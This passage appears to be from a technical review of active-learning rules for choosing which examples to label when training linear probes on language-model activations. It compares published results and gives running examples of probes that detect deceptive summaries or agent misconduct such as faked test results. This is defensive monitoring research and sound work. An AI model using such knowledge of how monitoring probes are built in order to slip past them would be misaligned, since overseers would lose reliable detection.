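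| Greedy k-medoids | (4, 0) and (−5, 0) | the outlier |

With two labels, greedy k-centres leaves the whole right cluster unlabelled. ProbCover also leaves a cluster unlabelled if its radius is so large that one ball covers both. Nearest-to-centroid choice picks (5, 1) because k-means puts the outlier in the right cluster, which moves the centroid up to (5, 2). TypiClust avoids this by measuring density instead of distance to the centroid. But a third TypiClust label would go to the outlier, which by then forms its own cluster. Ignoring clusters below a minimum size would prevent that.

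Sener and Savarese knew about the outlier problem, and one version of their method allows up to one example in 10,000 to go uncovered. They justified small covering radii with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, the gap between a model's average loss on the pool and on the labelled examples is at most a constant times the radius, plus a small sampling term. Equilbey found that even an improved bound of this kind is useful only when the radius is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples of different classes. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, greedy k-centres had to label 88–93% of the pool to reach a radius that small, depending on the distance used. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the rule at forty labels. Equilbey's results favour reducing the average distance over reducing the largest one.

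### Why typical examples should come first

Hacohen and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for starting with typical examples. Suppose a share p of inputs falls in an easy region and the rest in a hard one, and a separate classifier learns each. In the easy region, m labels leave an error of E(m). In the hard region a label is worth only a fraction α as much, so the error is E(αm). With m₁ and m₂ labels in the two regions, the total error is

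p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(αm₂).

Random drawing gives m₁ = pm and m₂ = (1 − p)m. Shifting a few labels towards the easy region lowers the total error if

p |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) |E′(α(1 − p)m)|.

In their example, E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, so the left side is 0.8e^(−0.8m) and the right side is 0.02e^(−0.02m). At m = 1 the two sides are 0.36 and 0.02, so extra labels should go in the easy region. The switch comes at m = 4.7, and by m = 10 the sides are 0.0003 and 0.016, so extra labels should go in the hard region. Hacohen and colleagues prove that a switch exists when the error falls faster than any power of m, but slower curves can also have one. For example, the switch comes at m = 7.9 when E(m) = 1/(1 + m).

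Typical examples, which lie in the densest regions, are the easy ones for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example, because each label there determines the predictions for many neighbours. A linear probe doesn't copy labels from neighbours, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. A probe also has one weight vector for the whole space, so a label from one region changes predictions in the other. The model of two separate classifiers doesn't allow for this.

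Uncertainty rules can fail early even when the uncertainty estimates are good. Hacohen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using margins from a network trained on all the labels. A new network that started with ten labels and added the ten images with the smallest margins each round did even worse than with the usual uncertainty rules. This agrees with the proof by Țifrea and colleagues that margin sampling can hurt even when it uses the true boundary.

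The theory doesn't define how many labels count as few. In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) describe three phases, in which the best strategy is first to label typical examples, then to improve coverage, then to label uncertain examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the first phase lasted until 6,700 labels for networks trained from scratch but only 700 for a linear classifier on a frozen representation. Gupte and colleagues used stronger frozen representations and found no such phases. Uncertainty rules that also enforced variety were competitive with TypiClust from about two labels per class. For a probe, the phase in which only typical examples are worth labelling may therefore be very short.

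### Combining layout with uncertainty

BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, asks how each label would change the classifier. It treats the current prediction as if it were the true label and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights. For a yes-or-no linear probe, this is

g = (p − ŷ)x,

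where ŷ is 1 if p is above one half and 0 otherwise. The gradient is long when the probe is uncertain, and it lies along the activation. BADGE draws the first example of a batch at random. It then draws each further one with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. This favours examples that are both uncertain and different from each other.

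The length of g is min(p, 1 − p) × ‖x‖, so an example with a long activation can have a long gradient even when the probe is confident about it. Suppose the left cluster centre in the example is labelled negative and the right one positive, and the probe's score is half the first coordinate. The outlier gets a probability of 0.92, the same as the centre of the right cluster. But its gradient has length 0.99, while the most uncertain points in the clusters have gradients of length 0.48. If the random first choice falls in a cluster, the next choice is the outlier 86–90% of the time. Scaling the activations in the formula to length 1 reduces this to 27–53%.

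Gupte and colleagues built DropQuery for frozen representations. In the first round, it clusters the activations and picks the example nearest each centroid. In each later round, it makes three copies of every activation and sets a random 75% of the entries in each copy to zero. An example becomes a candidate if the predicted class changes for at least two of its copies. DropQuery then groups the candidates into as many clusters as there are examples to label in that round and picks the candidate nearest each centroid.

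The majority test suits problems with many classes, where the altered copies can scatter over many wrong answers, but a yes-or-no probe has only one wrong answer. Even for an example on the boundary, the prediction flips only about half the time, so it becomes a candidate with probability one half. An example that flips 30% of the time becomes one with probability 0.22. With more copies, even fewer examples would pass, since hardly any flip more than half the time in the long run. A developer adapting DropQuery to a probe should make many copies and rank examples by how often they flip, instead of using the majority test.

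A rule that combines uncertainty and clustering can apply either one first. Ahmadnia, Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification*, tried both orders while fine-tuning language models on 10 to 100 labels. One version shortlists the 100 most uncertain texts, groups them into ten clusters and labels the text nearest each centroid. The other groups the whole pool into ten clusters and labels the most uncertain text in each. Clustering first is safer when the probe is poor, because a shortlist can come entirely from one unusual part of the pool. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, avoid the choice of order. They weight coverage by uncertainty, which gives ordinary coverage when all examples are about equally uncertain.

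*Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) runs greedy k-centres on predicted probabilities instead of features. For a yes-or-no probe, the probabilities lie on a line from 0 to 1, so the rule would spread labels evenly from confident negatives to confident positives. Using probabilities worked better than using raw features on nearly all the paper's datasets, but not where the classifier was still close to guessing.

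### Does nearness mean sameness?

A linear probe can detect a concept well even when the distances between activations barely reflect it. Suppose the means of the positives and negatives differ by 2 standard deviations along one direction, and the activations have the same standard deviation along each of 100 other directions unrelated to the concept. The ideal linear probe has an AUROC of 0.92. But the average squared distance is 202 between two examples of the same class and 206 between two of different classes. If we have one labelled example of each class and give a new example the label of the nearer one, we are right only 55% of the time.

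Close neighbours probably have opposite labels more often among conversations than among photographs. An honest and a deceptive summary of the same loan application share their topic, format and most of their words, so their activations may be close together. TypiClust would then label at most one of them, even though the difference between them is what the probe needs to learn. *SUPClust* (Ono, Aczel and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that borders between clusters match borders between classes. Its rule labels fairly typical examples that lie towards neighbouring clusters. The borders matched well for CIFAR-10, but they may not for deception.

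ProbCover's method for setting its radius depends on the same assumption. Yehuda and colleagues run k-means with one cluster per class, treat the clusters as labels, and choose the largest radius at which 95% of the balls contain points from only one cluster. A yes-or-no concept gives two clusters, which would probably separate code from prose or English from other languages. Most balls would stay within one of these broad groups even at a large radius, so the method would choose a radius far too big for the concept.

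Text length can also affect how typical an example looks. If token activations varied independently, averaging 500 of them would leave about 4.5 times less random variation than averaging 25. Long conversations would then be close together and look typical, while short ones would look like outliers. Real token activations are correlated, so the effect should be weaker, but it's worth comparing the lengths of the chosen examples with those of the pool.

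Once some examples are labelled, Equilbey's measure of impurity directly checks whether nearby examples tend to share a label. Impurity is the share of examples whose nearest labelled example has a different label. With forty labels, one can estimate it by comparing each labelled example with its nearest labelled neighbour. In a balanced set, a result near 50% means that an example's nearest neighbour is almost no help in predicting its label, although an estimate from forty labels is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

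### Layers, centring and whitening

The choice of layer and distance measure can change which examples are neighbours. Machnio and colleagues ran TypiClust on embeddings from several pretrained image networks. At the same number of labels, it barely beat random sampling with one network and passed 50% accuracy with another. A developer starting without labels can't choose the layer by probe performance, but the selection rule can use a different layer from the probe, or even a different model.

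Language-model activations can share a very large common component. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.997 between random GPT-2 vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a milder case in Gemma-2. In the model's deeper layers, the distance from the common centre to a token type's average activation was 0.6 to 0.7 times the distance from zero to that centre. This implies typical cosines of about 0.7.

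Centring subtracts the pool's average activation from each activation. This changes cosines but not straight-line distances, so it doesn't affect k-means, greedy k-centres or ProbCover when they use those distances. It does affect BADGE and any method that scales activations to length 1.

Centring doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08 among groups of the same type, such as combinations of education and income.

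A few very large entries can also dominate the similarity between activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in models such as BERT and GPT-2, often just one to three dimensions determined similarity, whether measured by cosine or straight-line distance. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation corrected this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the entries of a language model's activations are an arbitrary set of axes, so there is no geometric reason to equalise the spread along those axes in particular.

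Whitening equalises the directions in which the data actually vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a regularised version,

y = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation, the columns of V are the principal directions, Λ holds the variances along them, and ε is 0.0001 times the largest variance. Estimating V and Λ takes no labels, so this step can use the whole pool. A direction with variance λ ends up with variance λ/(λ + ε), so only directions with very little variance stay small.

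Whitening makes irrelevant directions count as much as important ones. If all 4,096 directions were normally distributed with variance 1, the distance between two random examples would average 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1. All examples would be about equally far apart, and there would be no clusters to find. Keeping only the top 50 or so principal components before whitening is a reasonable compromise. Running a rule with two different distances and comparing the examples it chooses shows how much the selection depends on the distance, and requires no labels.

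### Known kinds or clusters?

Developers often know each example's product, its language, or whether the conversation includes tool calls. Stratified choice divides the pool into these known kinds and draws a fixed number at random from each. It doesn't use activations, so the problems with distances don't affect it. With 60 labels and six kinds, it draws ten examples of each kind. Drawing at random from the whole pool would give only three examples, on average, of a kind that makes up 5% of the pool.

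Clustering covers the kinds of example that matter only if the clusters follow those kinds, and Checkervarty found that distinct directions in activation space did not show which kinds needed their own labels. But clustering can reveal a kind that nobody had thought to list. One can cross-tabulate clusters against known kinds before labelling anything. If every cluster contains the same mixture of kinds, the clusters are following something else, and stratified choice is more likely to cover the kinds.

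Nobody seems to have compared the two methods for probes on language models. The nearest evidence is from Hacohen and colleagues, who got lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the most typical image in each cluster with a random one. Choosing typical images therefore helped beyond spreading the labels over clusters, which suggests labelling typical examples within each known kind. But the clusters in that dataset largely matched the classes. Where clusters don't match the classes, a typical example of a kind may be typical only in topic and length. Drawing at random within each kind avoids that bias.

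## Do these rules beat random labelling?

Rules based on a classifier's uncertainty usually beat random labelling, but often by only one or two percentage points of accuracy. This evidence comes from text and image classifiers, because there seems to be no published comparison of selection rules for probes on a language model's intermediate layers. The largest reported gains are for tasks with dozens of classes, where a small random sample misses some classes. With a yes-or-no concept, a random sample is unlikely to miss a class unless the concept is rare.

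### Text classifiers on frozen embeddings

In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to training a probe. They trained logistic regression on frozen text embeddings from seven language models. Five were near the top of MTEB, a text-embedding leaderboard, and the other two were BERT and its successor ModernBERT. The ten classification tasks had between 2 and 77 classes. Each run had 20 rounds of selection, and they retrained the classifier from scratch after every round. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

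The first comparison was between random drawing, TypiClust and CoreSet (greedy k-centres) as ways of choosing the first examples to label. TypiClust most often gave the best classifier for initial sets of up to about 250 to 300 labels. With larger sets, random drawing did about as well. CoreSet was consistently worse than random drawing, as one would expect from a rule that picks outliers.

TypiClust's advantage depended heavily on the task. It was large on Banking77, where the classifier sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and with the best embeddings it lasted beyond 500 labels. On QNLI, where the classifier has to tell whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the choice of first examples hardly mattered, even with only 50 of them.

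Rauch and colleagues suggest that informed starts help less on simple tasks, whose classes may be easier to separate. But QNLI doesn't look simple. They set each task's label budget at the point where labelling more random examples stopped improving BERT, and QNLI's budget of 4,500 was the second largest of the ten. Another possible explanation is that TypiClust groups texts by topic, and a sentence that answers a question usually has the same topic as one that doesn't. Honest and deceptive replies to the same request also usually share a topic.

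Even where TypiClust gave a better start, runs that began with random labels caught up within about 5 to 10 rounds.

For the later rounds, Rauch and colleagues counted how often each of seven selection rules and random drawing outperformed each of the others across tasks, models and rounds. BADGE, entropy sampling and margin sampling won 62–74% of their pairings on average, and CoreSet won 15%. These averages include pairings with weak opponents such as CoreSet, so they overstate how reliably a rule beats a competent alternative. They also ignore the size of each win, so a rule that was always 0.1 points better would win every pairing. The 1,400 combinations of task, model and round are far from independent, because successive rounds share most of their labels.

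Margin sampling was the best rule in over 35% of cases after the first rounds, while entropy sampling and BADGE each came first in about 20%. When the task was to sort news stories, encyclopedia entries or short questions by type, margin sampling came first 76–94% of the time. On harder tasks, such as Banking77, entropy sampling or BADGE usually came first. Margin and entropy sampling choose the same examples for a yes-or-no probe, so their good overall results matter more here than the differences between them.

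Rauch and colleagues used budgets of 500 to 5,000 labels, much larger than in a few-shot project. On QNLI, each round added roughly 200 labels, so someone with 200 labels in total would have to stop about where the study's comparison of later rounds begins.

### Classes that random labels miss

The centroid starts that Gupte and colleagues tested on images gave much larger early gains, probably in large part because they covered classes that a random sample misses. This advantage faded in their CIFAR-100 results.

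If C classes are equally common, n random labels miss any given class with probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. With 100 classes and 100 labels, this is the 37% mentioned earlier, so accuracy on a balanced test set can be at most 63% on average. The random start reached 48.0%. The centroid start reached 72.4%, so it must have covered at least 72 classes on average.

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, as the number of labels grew. The second column gives the share of classes that a fully random sample would miss, calculated from the formula above.

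| Labels | Classes missed | Random start, then random | Centroid start, then random | Centroid start, then margin | Centroid start, then entropy | Centroid start, then CoreSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 48.0 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| 200 | 13% | 64.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| 400 | 2% | 78.8 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 81.9 |
| 800 | 0.03% | 86.0 | 86.4 | 88.3 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
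| 1,600 | 0% | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

The advantage of the centroid start fell from 24.4 points to 13.6, 3.7 and 0.4 as the missing classes gained labels. There is almost no such gain for a balanced yes-or-no concept, because even ten random labels nearly always include both classes.

A yes-or-no concept can behave like a task with many classes if it covers several kinds of example. Suppose there are six kinds, each with positives and negatives, and all twelve groups are equally common. On average, labelling ten random examples leaves 42% of the groups with no labelled example, and labelling thirty leaves 7%. Covering every group should help instruction-following probes, which generalised poorly in Checkervarty's tests to kinds of example missing from their training data, but it would make little difference to high-stakes probes.

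When all runs had the same centroid start, the rules differed from random labelling by much less. Margin sampling was 1.0 to 1.9 points better, CoreSet was 0.4 to 1.9 points worse, and entropy sampling was up to 3.7 points worse.

Entropy sampling probably did badly because each round added 100 images, and the 100 most uncertain images can be very similar. Gupte and colleagues also shortlisted the 5,000 most uncertain images, grouped them into 100 clusters and labelled one image from each, with dropout applied to the predictions. When the starting images were chosen at random, this raised accuracy at 400 labels from 70.4% to 86.7%, compared with 78.8% for random labelling. Some of the improvement may again have come from finding missing classes.

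Gupte and colleagues built DropQuery from these findings. It was significantly more accurate than random labelling in 91% of rounds, averaged over eight image datasets. All eight have dozens or hundreds of classes, so this rate may not carry over to a probe.

### A grid of 4.6 million combinations

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, started every run with one labelled example of each class, so missing classes can't explain any of the gains they found. They used 92 datasets, 100 starting points for each, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes from 1 to 100, and three types of classifier. Running these roughly 4.6 million combinations took 3.6 million hours of processor time.

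Only the margin rules beat random labelling overall. On most datasets, the differences between rules were smaller than 1 percent.

The grid may understate how much selection helps when the labelling budget is small. Gonsior and colleagues scored each run by its average over the whole learning curve. They note that most of the gain from active learning comes in the early rounds and that the curves end up close together, so averaging dilutes an early advantage. Someone who can label only forty examples would care only about the early rounds.

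The overall ranking is also less reliable because it counts failed runs as zero. About 1.6% of the combinations exceeded a time limit of five minutes per round, and others failed because of software errors. If a rule failed in 1% more of its runs than random labelling did, its average score would drop by about 1%, which is as large as the typical difference between rules. Entropy sampling's rank just below random labelling is therefore weak evidence that it is worse.

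Implementation details also mattered. Three uncertainty rules from one software library gave results more similar to each other than to those of the same rules in other libraries. Even the results of two implementations of random sampling had a correlation of only 78.5%, which shows how much of the variation was due to chance.

This sensitivity may explain why published comparisons so often disagree. When Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of fewer than 2,000 combinations from their grid, the rankings of the rules varied widely. With more than 4,000, the rankings almost always correlated strongly with the full grid's ranking. A developer who compares three rules on one concept with five random seeds has only fifteen runs, so a different rule could easily win on the next concept.

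None of the 92 datasets consisted of language-model activations, and none of the three classifiers was linear. Some earlier benchmarks were more similar to probing, but their results were no more encouraging. Gonsior and colleagues report that Yang and Loog compared rules for logistic regression on 47 datasets in 2018 and found none that consistently beat random labelling. In 2023, Lu, Li and Lin compared rules for yes-or-no classification, and more than half had no significant advantage over random labelling.

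### Bayesian selection of human preferences

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested Bayesian rules on language model activations. They trained an ensemble of small neural networks on last-layer activations of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The preference labels are binary, like a probe's, and noisy, since labellers in such studies typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

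On Reddit posts, BALD was no better than random labelling. The pool held 92,858 pairs of summaries but only about 14,000 different posts, and about 30% of the pairs in a typical BALD batch repeated a post that was already in the batch. Melo and colleagues therefore developed BAL-PM, which also favours posts in parts of the activation space with few labels. It chooses the pair with the highest value of

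BALD + β [ log D − ψ(n + 1)/d ].

Here D is twice the distance from the post to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the posts, n is the number of labelled posts no farther away than that neighbour, and d is the number of entries in an activation. The weight β balances the two parts, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The bracket is large for a post that is far from others and has few labelled neighbours. After each choice, the method updates n for nearby posts, so the next example in the same batch tends to come from elsewhere.

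BAL-PM matched random labelling with about 33% fewer labels, and with 31–32% fewer when Melo and colleagues used models with 70 and 140 billion parameters.

The difference in performance was small. The average log loss on Reddit posts stayed between roughly 0.61 and 0.63 for most of the range from 2,000 to 24,000 labels, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When more labels reduce the loss this little, a tiny improvement in the classifier can correspond to a large saving in labels. Melo and colleagues also used 33,083 further labels to decide when to stop training, which is more than the largest training set they tested.

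The results were better on unfamiliar data. When a classifier trained only on Reddit posts predicted preferences between summaries of news articles, BAL-PM needed about 68% fewer labels than random labelling, and BALD also beat random labelling. This is a single case with only 2,284 test pairs, but it suggests that choosing examples might help more when the monitored data differ from the pool.

If choosing the examples reduced the number of labels a probe needs by one third, 30 chosen labels would be as good as 45 random ones. Interpolating between the measured points on Checkervarty's learning curves for real examples, we estimate that AUROC would rise by about 0.025 for high-stakes situations and 0.06 for instruction-following. The improvement for high-stakes situations is not much larger than the variation between single random draws, so it would be hard to notice in one project. The one-third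 reduction was measured at thousands of labels, and nobody has shown that it also holds at thirty.

The formula would also need adjusting. With activations of 4,096 entries, going from 0 to 10 labelled neighbours lowers the bracket by only 0.0007, while being 1% further from all neighbours raises it by 0.01. The score would therefore mostly favour isolated examples, whether or not their neighbours had labels. Reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions first would give more weight to the labelled neighbours. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that nonsensical prompts can get high scores if their activations are spread out.

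### Do activations show which examples are useful?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a model's activations indicate which examples are worth labelling. Both chose examples for a prompt and trained no classifier, so they are only indirectly relevant to probes. However, their budgets of 1 to 30 examples are closer to a few-shot project's than those in the studies above.

*Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) reported a negative result for choosing prompt examples by their activations. For each of four tasks, they placed about 1,000 candidate examples, one at a time, before every test question. They compared the model's accuracy with simple summaries of its activations, such as their average absolute size, variance and largest entry. The rank correlation between a summary and accuracy was never stronger than 0.33. When they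 examined one model and task more closely, picking the candidate with the highest, middle or lowest value of a summary never found the best example.

*Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that its method, NeuFS, beat random selection. NeuFS records which neurons contribute most to the model's answer for each candidate. It puts candidates with overlapping sets of neurons into as many groups as there are examples to label, then takes one from each group, favouring candidates that are close to the group's centre and activate many different neurons. The paper treats activating many different neurons as a sign that the model is likely to make mistakes. Averaged over budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30 examples, accuracy was 0.2 to 8.6 points higher than with random examples, across four models and three tasks.

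One of these tasks was to decide whether a comment on a student's essay explains its reasoning. The next table gives the average accuracy in percent. "Mixed entropy" means taking examples from every level of uncertainty instead of only the highest.

| Model | Random | Highest entropy | Mixed entropy | TypiClust | NeuFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
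| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 55.7 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 55.7 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 72.5 |

For every model, choosing the most uncertain examples did worse than random selection, and mixing levels of uncertainty did better. Entropy sampling, which also favours uncertain examples, succeeded in Rauch and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used far more labels. Examples in a prompt are also meant to show the model what the task is, and borderline cases may do that badly even if they would help to place a classifier's boundary.

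The random baseline is a weak point of this comparison. Chen and colleagues used one random draw at each budget, the same one for every model. An unlucky draw would lower the random column in all four rows, so the rows are not independent confirmations. Chen and colleagues also set NeuFS's two settings differently for each model and task, while random drawing has no settings to adjust.

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Osman and colleagues reduced each activation to a measure of its size or spread, which discards the direction that a linear probe uses. NeuFS uses information about which neurons are active to choose examples that differ from each other. On the hardest task, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen3-4B did best when NeuFS ignored the number of active neurons and relied on the groups alone. Giving that number a lot of weight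 made results much worse for both Qwen models. The useful part of NeuFS may therefore be the variety of its examples.

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the number of neurons that the chosen examples activate and the resulting accuracy. They calculated it from the averages of 20 bins, which removes most of the scatter between individual sets of examples, and the bins differed in accuracy by only a few points. Osman and colleagues' 0.33 is for individual examples, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

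In another experiment, more relevant to probes, Chen and colleagues replaced the neuron patterns with text embeddings from two other models and kept the rest of the method the same. Accuracy on the essay comments fell from 71.1% to 68.7% with one embedding model and 65.0% with the other. This is some evidence that a model's own activations can be better than a separate model's embeddings for choosing varied examples.

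Choosing examples because their activations are rare looks less promising. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, tested this with a network that finds objects in photographs. They used two datasets and two pairs of random seeds, and in all four settings random labelling beat rarity-based selection, entropy sampling and a version of BADGE. At one stage, rarity-based selection found images containing more mistakes than Nakaya and colleagues' own method did, yet the network trained on them was less accurate. This suggests that a model can't necessarily learn from an example it gets wrong. However, the network was retrained in full on thousands of images, so the result may not apply to a probe.

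### The missing test for probes

A direct test would compare selection rules on intermediate-layer activations for a named concept, such as deception or high-stakes situations. Recent work on probes with few labels has mostly addressed other questions. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for instance, compared linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes, and one that scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the average positive minus that to the average negative. These comparisons can help researchers choose a probe when positives are scarce, but they don't show which examples to label.

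The available studies differ from such a test in three main ways, most obviously in the number of labels. Rauch and colleagues tested initial sets as small as 20 to 50 examples, but only for rules based on the layout of the embeddings. They applied the uncertainty rules later, once the classifier had enough labels to give reasonable probabilities. With twenty labels, a probe's probabilities are much less reliable, but each added label improves the probe more, and it isn't clear which effect matters more for these rules.

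The features also differ. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which helps any rule that relies on distances. The middle layers of a chat model are not trained this way, and their activations may cluster by format or length instead. Rauch and colleagues found that TypiClust tended to help more with embeddings that ranked higher on the leaderboard, so its benefit may be smaller on raw activations. Margin sampling did well with both weak and strong embeddings, so it is a safer choice for a probe after the first few tens of labels.

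Nearly all of these studies tested the classifier on data like the pool. A developer may have to label public or synthetic conversations and then monitor real users, whose conversations look different. Of these tests, only Melo and colleagues' news test resembles this situation, and selection saved the most labels there. EPIG is the rule designed for this case, but none of the experiments above included it. Melo and colleagues suggest rules of this type as future work.

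## What if the concept is rare?

If one conversation in 100 shows the concept, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no positive examples (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. Finding ten positives by random sampling takes about 1,000 labels on average.

Many concepts are much rarer than that. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a content filter. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At 0.04%, you would have to label 2,500 randomly drawn examples on average to find one positive, and about 5,800 to have a 90% chance of finding any. If you can label only a few hundred, you have to either search for positives or work with only a handful.

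### Finding the first positives

A search for a rare concept has to start from an example. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) starts from dictionary sentences. It tells apart the meanings of a word, such as bass the fish and bass the low sound, using logistic regression on frozen BERT embeddings, which is very close to training a linear probe. The method measures the distance dᵢ from each pool sentence to the dictionary's example of the rare meaning, then draws sentences to label with probability proportional to exp(−dᵢ/λ). A smaller λ keeps the search closer to the example. Once the method has found the rare meaning, it switches to an uncertainty rule.

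They tested this on Reddit comments for 21 words. When the rare meaning appeared once for every 200 uses of the common one, accuracy with 100 labels was 11% higher than with random sampling and 5% higher than with uncertainty rules alone. The method helped on two thirds of the words and made no significant difference on the rest. The gains were smaller when the rare meaning was even rarer, because even a search near a good example then seldom finds another.

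Hartford and colleagues also tried an idealised search that always supplied examples of each meaning. It typically passed 80% accuracy with fewer than ten examples, so the main difficulty was finding positives; once they had some, placing the boundary was easy.

A developer with no real example can create a synthetic one. Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021), in *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, searched for rare traffic signs and got similar results with one synthetic image and with one real image. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write the first examples. Their prompts varied the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level, which helps make the examples more varied.

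### Highest scores or greatest uncertainty?

With a first probe trained, the simplest search labels the pool examples that the probe scores highest. Suppose a share π of the pool is positive, and a threshold catches a share r of the positives and a share f of the negatives. The share of positives among the examples above the threshold is then

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of positives at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. If 0.1% of examples were positive, labelling only those above that threshold would find about one positive per 24 labels, compared with one per 1,000 for random sampling. A probe trained on three positives would do worse, but even a much weaker one would save a lot of labels.

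While the probe gives every example in the pool a probability below one half, choosing the most uncertain examples is the same as choosing the highest-scoring ones. This is common at first, because a probe trained mostly on negatives gives low probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues found that ranking by probability worked well even though the probabilities were usually quite low. The two rules choose different examples once some score above one half, which happens sooner if the training gives both classes equal weight. After that, choosing by highest score keeps finding clear positives, while choosing by uncertainty finds borderline cases.

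Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) compared the two rules in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, using logistic regression on frozen image embeddings. They tested 450 concepts, each making up 0.11–0.20% of a pool of 639,906 photographs. They began with 5 positives and 95 negatives per concept and labelled 2,000 images in total. They measured average precision, which is the share of positives among the images ranked at or above each positive, averaged over all the positives.

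| Rule | Average precision | Share of all positives found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.436 | – |
| Most uncertain | 0.695 | 57% |
| Highest score | 0.693 | 75% |
| Training on the whole labelled pool | 0.699 | 100% |

Random drawing would have added only two to four positives to the original five, which explains most of its deficit. The search found many more positives than the uncertainty rule, but the extra ones did not improve the classifier. The advantage over random drawing also appeared early, with a rule that multiplies uncertainty by average similarity to the pool reaching 0.506 with 200 labels, including the initial 100. Greedy k-centres never beat random drawing, because it spreads labels evenly across the pool and so puts almost none in the tiny part that the concept occupies.

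These results depend on positives lying close together. Coleman and colleagues got much better results on clustered concepts such as "monster truck" than on scattered ones such as "meal". Examples of deception are probably scattered too, since a deceptive reply can be about anything.

Searching for positives for too long can make a classifier worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, fine-tuned a small language model on imbalanced text datasets after labelling 10% or 20% of the pool. Labelling the likeliest positives gave lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) than random drawing in eight of ten comparisons. On film reviews with 10% labelled, balanced accuracy was 78.7% with the likeliest positives, 87.7% with random drawing and 89.4% with margin sampling. The budgets were large enough, and the imbalance mild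 enough, that random drawing could already supply plenty of rare examples. In one dataset, the rarest of six classes made up 3.9% of the pool.

It therefore seems sensible to search for positives only until the probe has enough to learn from, then switch to labelling the examples with the most uncertain predictions. Checkervarty's probes achieved half their gain on a single kind of example with 7 to 17 labels, half of them positive, so a dozen positives of each kind is a reasonable point to switch.

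### When the search finds only one kind

A probe trained on one kind of positive gives high scores mainly to similar examples. If the first verified case of misconduct is a faked test result, the search may return a hundred faked test results and no concealed emails. Uncertainty rules can fail in the same way, by refining the boundary around the positives already found. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) calls this path dependence, and earlier work called it the missed cluster effect.

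How serious this is depends on how well a probe trained on one kind of positive detects the others. In Checkervarty's real data, a probe trained on one kind ranked other kinds with an AUROC of 0.87 for high-stakes situations and 0.59 for instruction-following. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of negatives catches 23% of an unseen kind of high-stakes conversation but only 2% of an unseen kind of instruction failure. If the unseen kind makes up 1% of the pool, it would account for 19% of the flagged examples in the high-stakes case and 2% in the other, leaving aside positives of the familiar kind. Random drawing would give 1%, so the search would be hardly better at discovering a new kind of instruction failure.

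Lesci and Vlachos handle rare classes by considering only part of the pool, which changes every round. Their method picks ten varied labelled examples from each class as anchors, retrieves the 50 pool examples nearest to each anchor, and applies an ordinary selection rule to those neighbours. They tested it on four text tasks whose rare classes made up 0.09–1% of the pool, fine-tuning whole language models on thousands of labels.

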